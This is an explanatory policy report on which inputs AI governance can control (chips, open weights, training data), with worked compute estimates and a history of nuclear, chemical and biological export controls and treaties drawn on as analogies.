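# Which inputs AI governance regimes cover: chips, open weights and training data

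## Chips, weights and training data, and what it means to control them

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, treaties and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns finished products, but some of it concerns inputs, the things people need to build or run an AI system. These include advanced chips, the data a model learns from, and the weights of existing models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Governments have mostly exempted weights that a developer has published, and have barely regulated training data. How much this uneven coverage matters depends on how far one input can make up for a lack of another.

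### What each input contributes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and saves the numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs to this process into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", and adds the human talent that all three require.

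Chips supply the compute. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for rendering images and which performs very many simple operations at once. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Union's Joint Research Centre. Running a trained model, which is called inference, also requires chips. One copy of a frontier model (one near the highest capability reached so far) may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run so many copies that, as Sastry and colleagues note, inference takes up most AI compute.

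Training data determines what a model can learn. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a network design almost the same as Llama 2's, and attributes Llama 3's better performance mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale.

Weights are the output of one developer's training run and an input for anyone else who obtains them. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes them as capturing what the model has learned. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

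### Counting training compute

The standard measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters (roughly, the weights used to process each token) and D is the number of training tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6ND goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured how a model's error falls as size, data and compute grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of six. When the network makes a prediction, each active parameter is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating corrections from the error then takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

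Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes C = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give a second method, which relates compute to hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for an H100 (989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), the example takes about five million chip-hours, which is three weeks on 10,000 chips or nearly 580 years on one. Meta budgeted about four times as much compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and the largest runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

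The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those of "attention", the step in which the network relates tokens to one another. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. The error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the simple estimate differed by about 6% from a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

Using the wrong N in the formula is a worse mistake. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, so N should count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. The formula puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times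 too high.

The compute used in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, has to be counted separately. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another to compare them with a reference model, and then an ordinary training step. By the same arithmetic, the total is about ten operations per parameter per token, compared with six for an ordinary training step alone.

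### How one input stands in for another

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that, under the formula, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens, and vice versa. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the example could also train a model of 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The two models would not be equally good, but the smaller one would cost half as much to run, so a developer with plenty of data and few chips for inference has a reason to choose it.

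Downloading weights is a far bigger shortcut, because it avoids both the training run and the collection of 15 trillion tokens. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens with the example model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or one 45-billionth of the compute used in training. Changing the model takes more compute than running it, but fine-tuning, which means continued training on a small new dataset, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the example model, 1% is two weeks on 150 chips. However, downloaders can get only weights that somebody has published or failed to protect. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), released in November 2025, published models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

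Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require access to the other model's weights. The outputs serve as data that would otherwise be expensive to collect. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that builds on existing weights must include the compute used to train them when it assesses whether its model poses systemic risk. A provider that distils need not count the compute used to train the parent model, although it does count the compute used to generate training text that is not public.

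Compute at run time can also replace compute in training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that a smaller model can match a larger one, within limits, by reasoning at length or by writing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate problem for rules based on training compute, because the gain requires no extra training. It does require chips, so it helps a downloader with a large cluster much more than one with a single machine.

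Finally, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take between 1.5 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now. That range is too wide to plan around with confidence, but even the slowest rate would cut the compute needed ninefold in two years.

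### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

How much of this is available to outsiders depends on how a developer releases a model. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests over the network, often paying by the token. The developer can watch for misuse, cut a customer off, or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the weights after release, that fine-tuning can remove safeguards cheaply, and that licence terms forbidding certain uses are hard to enforce.

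Many companies call their open-weight models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* reserves the term for weights released with the code used to derive them and information about the training data. The definition does not treat training data as equivalent to source code, because the Initiative argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. The difference matters for control because someone with only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. With the full data and code, they could also learn how to make the next model, though they would need the chips to do it.

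A model can also be partly open. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes openness as a spectrum across weights, code, data and documentation. A developer can release a model in stages, or give selected outsiders limited access for a set purpose such as safety research.

### Where a rule can attach

A rule on an input sets conditions on having or using that input. It might require a licence for a certain class of chip, or a report on any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate training compute before training begins. Its weakness is that FLOP don't measure how dangerous a model is. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between compute in the main training phase and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and longer reasoning at run time. They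 still consider compute the best early measure available, provided regulators use it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

A capability rule relies on tests of the trained model, for instance of its skill at breaking into computer systems. This comes closer to the actual concern, but the results are available only once the weights exist and a thief could copy them. In 2024, Bateman and colleagues also described model evaluation as still in its infancy.

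A different approach, familiar in most industries, is to restrict harmful uses of a product. A purpose rule of this kind applies to criminals but not researchers, though it can be enforced only if the criminals can be found. Sastry and colleagues doubt that purpose rules are enough for the gravest risks, because individual copies of a model run on too few machines for a regulator to notice, and a single use, such as designing a new pathogen, could do harm far out of proportion to its scale.

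Export law governs transfers, such as sales, shipments abroad and files sent to foreign recipients, and its reach depends largely on what counts as a transfer. A company that rents time on chips in another country imports no chips, so a rule written for shipments will not cover this remote access unless it explicitly includes it.

Real regimes combine these approaches. American chip controls restrict the transfer of a listed input. The EU considers both compute and capability when deciding whether a model is "general-purpose". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model above the compute threshold still does not count as "general-purpose" if it can only forecast the weather.

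### Why chips came first

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of compute-based rules, argues that they became popular because export agencies already knew how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit facilities, and chips suited these methods. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, see this fit as a strength. They name four properties that make compute governable and rate other parts of the training process on each.

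| Property | Compute | Training data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because large clusters fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and because one user's computation leaves less for another. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Supply is concentrated in very few firms. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. These conditions may not last, and Sastry and colleagues themselves mention hidden data centres, training spread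 over many sites and increasingly powerful consumer chips.

Weights are hard to detect, since a 200-gigabyte file looks like any other and a copy can run almost anywhere. They are also hard to measure, because anyone can count parameters but the count does not show what the model can do. Weights do better on exclusion and concentration of supply, but only until release. Before then, few organisations can produce a frontier model, and a careful developer can keep outsiders away from the file. Afterwards, copying costs almost nothing and every holder is a potential supplier. Controls on weights therefore have little effect unless they work before release.

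Training data is just as hard to detect. A company can use contracts and good security to keep a collection private, but it cannot retrieve text that others have already copied from the public web. Tokens are easy to count, but their quality is hard to measure. Erben and colleagues add that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text, or which model wrote it. Supply is the least concentrated of all, since useful text comes from millions of sources. The low concentration rating fits general web text better than specialised material such as laboratory measurements on dangerous viruses, which may have only a handful of holders.

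If a regime restricts frontier capability or chips but leaves the other inputs open, people with few chips can still adapt and run models whose weights have been published. In the worked example, a developer without thousands of chips cannot realistically train the model from scratch. But once somebody publishes the weights, a laboratory with 150 chips can retrain it for a new purpose in two weeks, and anyone with a single eight-chip server can run it. What they could then do depends on how capable the best published weights are, and on whether the data for a dangerous skill is as easy to obtain as the weights.

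## 1946 to 2004: nuclear controls spread from material to dual-use equipment

In 1946 governments faced a similar problem with atomic energy. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a weapon. Over the next six decades governments built probably the most elaborate controls on any dual-use technology (one with both civil and military uses), and some recent proposals for AI treaties copy the nuclear institutions. The controls first covered nuclear material and then spread to equipment, usually after a country found a way around the existing rules.

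### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, headed its board of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied the main idea for their plan. The plan called for an international Atomic Development Authority to hold a worldwide monopoly on most major areas of atomic energy, according to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*.

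The consultants had rejected relying on inspection alone. In the extracts that Atomic Archive publishes as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they consider an agreement that would let nations run reactors for power but forbid them to put the plutonium in bombs. They argued that no inspectorate could give reasonable security against cheating, and that the ban itself would tempt rivals to evade it. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run such reactors, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because an unauthorised mine would itself be a violation. The Authority would also have to do its own research, since a police force would soon fall behind the technology. The consultants warned that no law of nature required enrichment plants to be as large or use as much power as those then at Oak Ridge, and gas centrifuges later made smaller plants that used less power possible.

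President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and verification afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

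Los Alamos National Laboratory treats the veto clause as Baruch's most important change, but a milder clause would probably not have saved the plan. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent while it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. This American account draws on American diplomats' reports, so it may understate how unattractive the offer looked from Moscow.

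### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States kept its atomic technology classified until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), an archival history of nuclear export controls, describes the declassification and exports that followed. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor without safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays out of weapons. This was partly because the two countries had agreed on the transfer before the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out safeguards.

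The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made safeguards a general obligation. Its text (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and also accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, the weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

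Under Article III.2, exporters may supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards. The same rule applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material that can sustain a chain reaction. That phrase covers a centrifuge but not the general-purpose machine tools used to shape its parts.

A group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, turned the phrase into a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards. According to a United Nations (2000) conference paper on the committee, Article III.2 matters mainly because it requires treaty members to demand safeguards even from buyers outside the treaty. The list was short, and Stewart found that contemporaries described it as a lowest common denominator. It also did not bind France, a major exporter that had stayed outside the treaty.

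### How inspectors count material

The standard safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, defines its objective as the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The main method resembles a stock audit. Each facility consists of one or more "material balance areas", and for each area the auditors calculate:

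material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The operator keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. The difference is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks inside pipes and filters. The agency therefore has to report the missing amount with its margin of error. Seals and cameras supplement the records.

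Paragraph 33 of the agreement excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards. Paragraph 34 requires states to report certain exports and imports of uranium at an early stage, but applies the full procedures only once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. These limits follow from an instruction elsewhere in the agreement to concentrate on material from which someone could readily make a weapon. Paragraph 14 also allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as powering a submarine.

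The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency sets an amount for each material and estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn that material into metal bomb components. For uranium, the amounts refer to uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates.

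| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a diversion before the conversion time runs out. The amounts are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. Adopting 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded, so any change leads to a political argument among its members.

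### India's test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974 India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device developed with the help of Canadian and American technology. In response, seven suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London in 1975. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann 2025) traces today's largest export control group to that meeting. France had not joined the treaty either, but it could take part because the group was separate from it.

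The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes how the members adopted the Zangger Committee's trigger list and added conditions of supply. Buyers had to protect the goods physically, accept limits on passing them on and promise not to use them for any nuclear explosion. Exporters agreed to show restraint in selling technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel.

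The supplier countries could not agree whether a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities ("full-scope safeguards") or only on what it imported. Under the weaker condition, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and build a second, uninspected one nearby. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted the stronger condition, but France refused. According to Stewart's account, which draws on British archives, the Carter administration then turned its attention to reprocessing, France argued that more meetings would anger developing countries, and after September 1977 the full group did not meet again for almost fourteen years.

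The engineer A. Q. Khan gave Pakistan centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, in 1974 and returned home the following year to run its enrichment programme. The programme exploited another gap in the controls by relying mainly on dual-use components, which were not on the trigger list. One was the inverter, which controls the frequency of the current to an electric motor. Lifts use inverters, but only some inverters run at the high frequencies that centrifuges need.

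By 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, but in October 1978 officials were still arguing over whether to control them. One Department of Trade official accepted controls reluctantly because he feared for non-nuclear trade. Britain had no suppliers' meeting at which to raise the matter, so it approached other governments individually, singling out five countries known to make inverters and six more that might be able to. By then Pakistan had working centrifuges. Another official said that treating every sale of such "grey area" goods as suspicious would seriously damage British exporters, while accepting each buyer's stated purpose would let some goods through to weapons programmes.

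### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the treaty and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under Security Council Resolution 687 discovered that it had kept significant nuclear activities secret (Mayhew 2023). Hirsch (2004) writes that the weapons programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. Some of the work had taken place at sites that inspectors visited, in buildings next to the ones they checked, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Material accounting had not revealed the programme because the safeguards system concentrated on material and activities that Iraq itself had declared.

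Export controls changed first. The suppliers met at The Hague in March 1991, and a working group spent nine months drafting controls on dual-use goods, which the members adopted in Warsaw in April 1992. The list covered 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* includes machine tools and lasers among its examples. The conditions are lighter than for trigger-list goods, since safeguards need only cover the activity or facility that receives the import. Members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence, which makes it harder for a buyer to take the same order to a second country.

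The Warsaw meeting also settled the older argument over full-scope safeguards by making them a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. France had already dropped its objection, and it joined the treaty later that year. Concern about Iraq created the political pressure for these changes, but suppliers had long known about the dual-use problem. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later made this point, and the British files on inverters support it.

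Improving inspections took longer, because the IAEA needed governments' consent to look beyond what they had declared. Under Programme 93+2, which began in 1993, the agency separated reforms it could make under existing agreements from those that required new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA says its Board of Governors approved in May 1997. States that adopt the protocol give inspectors wider access and more information, including details of trade in specified equipment and in materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite. These states also report research on enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, except for theoretical and basic scientific research.

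The protocol is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline the stronger inspections, though doing so may arouse suspicion. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) reported that by October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol and 129 had brought one into force.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Khan later sold centrifuge technology abroad, including to Libya. Suppliers' guidelines did little to constrain a private network, which could order parts in one country and ship them through another that had no relevant export law. According to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of Khan's black market in February 2004 prompted the Security Council to act.

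President George W. Bush had already announced in 2003 that the United States would seek a UN Security Council resolution. The five permanent members debated a draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state, whether or not it has joined any treaty, to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export, transit and re-export, as well as the financing and transport of such trade. This was a large extension of earlier suppliers' rules, which applied to governments that had chosen to join a group.

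Resolution 1540 calls on states to develop their own control lists (legal lists of goods that need an export licence) when necessary, rather than supplying a common one. It defines "related materials" as those covered by existing treaties, arrangements and national lists. Each state decides what counts as "appropriate" and "effective" control. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, sees the final text as a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept, narrower than the original initiative against proliferation.

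### Science, enrichment and states outside the treaty

None of these measures was meant to withdraw published physics. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, reproduced as Oppenheimer (1946), *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes the American monopoly as resting partly on knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, any of which could speed up a rival's work if passed on. Governments then deliberately spread much of the theory through declassification in the 1950s and the scientific exchange promised in Article IV. Controls could still work because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either takes specialised plant.

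Enrichment is a harder gap to close because a state may legally enrich uranium under safeguards. Article IV does not mention enrichment, but many governments read its right to peaceful nuclear energy as including it. The suppliers could agree only to exercise restraint in selling the technology.

A country that makes its own enriched reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and almost all the rest are uranium-238. To produce typical reactor fuel, with 4% uranium-235, an ideal plant would keep the 7 and remove about 825 of the others. Removing another 167 or so would bring the uranium to 90%, a typical level for weapons.

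Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They give uranium at each concentration x of uranium-235 a value, V(x), and calculate the work from the change in total value:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

work = P × V(product) + T × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms. If the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. The plant could first make 27 kg of 4% fuel, which takes about 143 units, and then enrich that fuel to 90% with the remaining 50. This assumes it recycles the leftovers from the second step, which are as rich as natural uranium. Making the fuel thus takes about 74% of the work needed to reach 90%. Reaching 20%, where highly enriched uranium begins, takes about 92%.

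On the same assumptions, a state that wanted one significant quantity at 90% could start with about 750 kg of uranium from its fuel stock and do 1,400 units of work instead of 5,400. It would first have to turn finished fuel back into a gas, and inspectors would probably notice the missing stock. But it would finish much sooner than if it had started from ore.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article X allows any member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India and Pakistan have applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they were rejected because they had not joined the treaty. In 2008, however, the group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards requirement.

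### Whether the controls slowed anyone down

Estimating the delay would require knowing how quickly each programme would have moved without controls, and the best evidence comes from individual cases. Under American pressure, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant. The cancellation closed off one source of plutonium and may have denied Pakistan a second route to the bomb, but Pakistan continued its enrichment work and had working centrifuges by 1978.

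Khan's preference for unlisted parts suggests that the trigger list had made direct purchases difficult, and finding substitutes presumably took time and money. But this inference is weak because he already had centrifuge designs and contacts among URENCO's suppliers. Stewart thinks that if supplier meetings had continued after 1977, suppliers would likely have had a way to coordinate controls on the goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. That is plausible, given how long Britain took to control inverters, but the archives cannot show how much this would have delayed either programme.

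Safeguards have a clearer record on the material they cover. Reviewing some thirty years of safeguards, the IAEA said it could give assurance that declared material had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. It named Iraq and North Korea as the two known cases of states breaking their obligations. Iraq is poor evidence for routine inspection, since exposing its programme took a war and a special Security Council mandate. The system has since grown, and in 2024 it covered 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

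### The complaint that supplier groups discriminate

Many developing countries saw the suppliers as a cartel of countries that already had nuclear technology and wanted to decide who else could get it. The complaint had some basis, since the guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and British officials listed protecting Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state among their aims. In the early 1990s the Ministry of Defence was still worried that dual-use controls might hamper purchases for Britain's nuclear weapons. In 1975 members had discussed admitting customer countries such as India and Pakistan, but they made no decision.

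Defenders of the controls reply that the treaty requires exporters to attach safeguards. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy only when it conforms with the promise not to build weapons. By 1978, when the suppliers published their guidelines, the group included the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany as well as Western countries. Reitmann adds that many states outside the group now follow its guidelines, partly to meet their duties under Resolution 1540. In 1981 Britain took the complaint seriously enough to propose controls on centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee instead, arguing that the committee's wider membership and basis in the treaty made it less open to the same complaint.

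This argument is a good defence of requiring safeguards, since a buyer with only peaceful plans can accept them and still receive the goods. It is less convincing for enrichment and reprocessing, where a supplier may refuse to sell even to a country that has accepted every inspection. It also does not address the inequality in the treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967.

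## 1972 to 2019: chemical and biological treaties control purposes as well as lists

Nuclear inspectors can look for diversion by counting material, because a bomb takes kilograms of it and few plants can make it. Counting works less well for toxic chemicals and bacteria. Industry makes some toxic chemicals by the million tonnes, and bacteria multiply, so a stolen sample may not noticeably reduce anyone's stock. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons therefore base their bans first on the purpose for which someone holds a substance. The chemical treaty adds lists and inspections, which the biological treaty lacks. A group of exporting countries keeps its own lists for both fields.

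### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Under Article I of the convention, which NTI reproduces, members promise never to make, keep or obtain biological agents or toxins unless a protective or other peaceful purpose justifies the type and quantity. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, a treaty rule that bans an agent or chemical based on why someone holds it, whether or not it appears on a list.

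Both type and quantity matter. A hospital laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests, and a vaccine manufacturer may grow far more of it. An army depot that held as much as the manufacturer, with no vaccine programme to explain it, would be in violation. The word "protective" also lets governments work with agents to test masks and medicines, but outsiders may find it hard to tell this defensive research from the early stages of a weapons programme.

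The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same method. In the text NTI publishes, Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against poisons. The types and quantities must also fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. In the University of Oslo's copy, the definition applies regardless of a chemical's origin or method of production, so it also covers substances invented after 1993.

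A closed list would have missed agents that a government had developed in secret, and a chemist could have evaded it by altering a listed molecule. Negotiators would also have had to either list industrial chemicals that armies had used as weapons in the First World War, which would have outlawed ordinary factories, or omit them and leave them legal as weapons.

A purpose rule has a disadvantage, because somebody has to establish the purpose. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to spare atomic inspectors that task. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem by requiring declarations and inspections where misuse would be most dangerous or easiest to hide.

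### Three schedules and the plants outside them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors cannot investigate every use of every chemical, so the convention's Annex on Chemicals sorts the most relevant ones into three lists called schedules. A chemical's place on a schedule determines who must report it and where inspectors go, but not whether it counts as a weapon.

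Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and their closest precursors. Each member may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals not on any schedule. The convention's Verification Annex sets annual thresholds for each.

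| Category | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

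The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemical, but for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals only production counts. Inspectors compare a site with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice, while Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants get five days.

The fourth category exists because a plant that makes pesticides or medicines may have the equipment and staff to make a weapon. Its rules are looser. Companies report the approximate number of plants and a range for total output, without naming each chemical. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The OPCW selects sites for inspection partly at random and may visit only a limited number per country each year.

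Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. In principle, this closes the gap that Iraq exploited in nuclear safeguards. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation that inspectors failed to confirm would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

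### Chlorine, a legal chemical and an illegal weapon

Water companies use chlorine as a disinfectant, and manufacturers use it to make plastics. It is not on any of the schedules, and because it contains no carbon, making it does not bring a plant into the fourth category either. If every stock of chlorine had to be declared, the OPCW would receive a flood of reports from waterworks and learn very little about weapons.

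Using chlorine to poison people still breaks the convention, as Chemistry World pointed out about attacks in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the towns of Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018. Syria denied this, but the other members suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

The purpose rule gave investigators and governments a legal basis for acting over chlorine, a chemical that nobody had to declare, but only years after the attacks. A government that can lawfully buy chlorine for its waterworks does not need a secret factory, and an inspector who found the cylinders before an attack would have had little reason to object.

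### How the Novichoks reached the list

The schedules took effect with the convention in April 1997 and did not change until June 2020 (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). During those years, published accounts claimed that Soviet scientists had investigated the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents more toxic than those on Schedule 1. The OPCW took up the matter only after someone used a Novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A second poisoning with the same chemical that June killed one person.

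Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW sent a team to collect samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, notes that Britain chose this route over the convention's formal clarification procedures.

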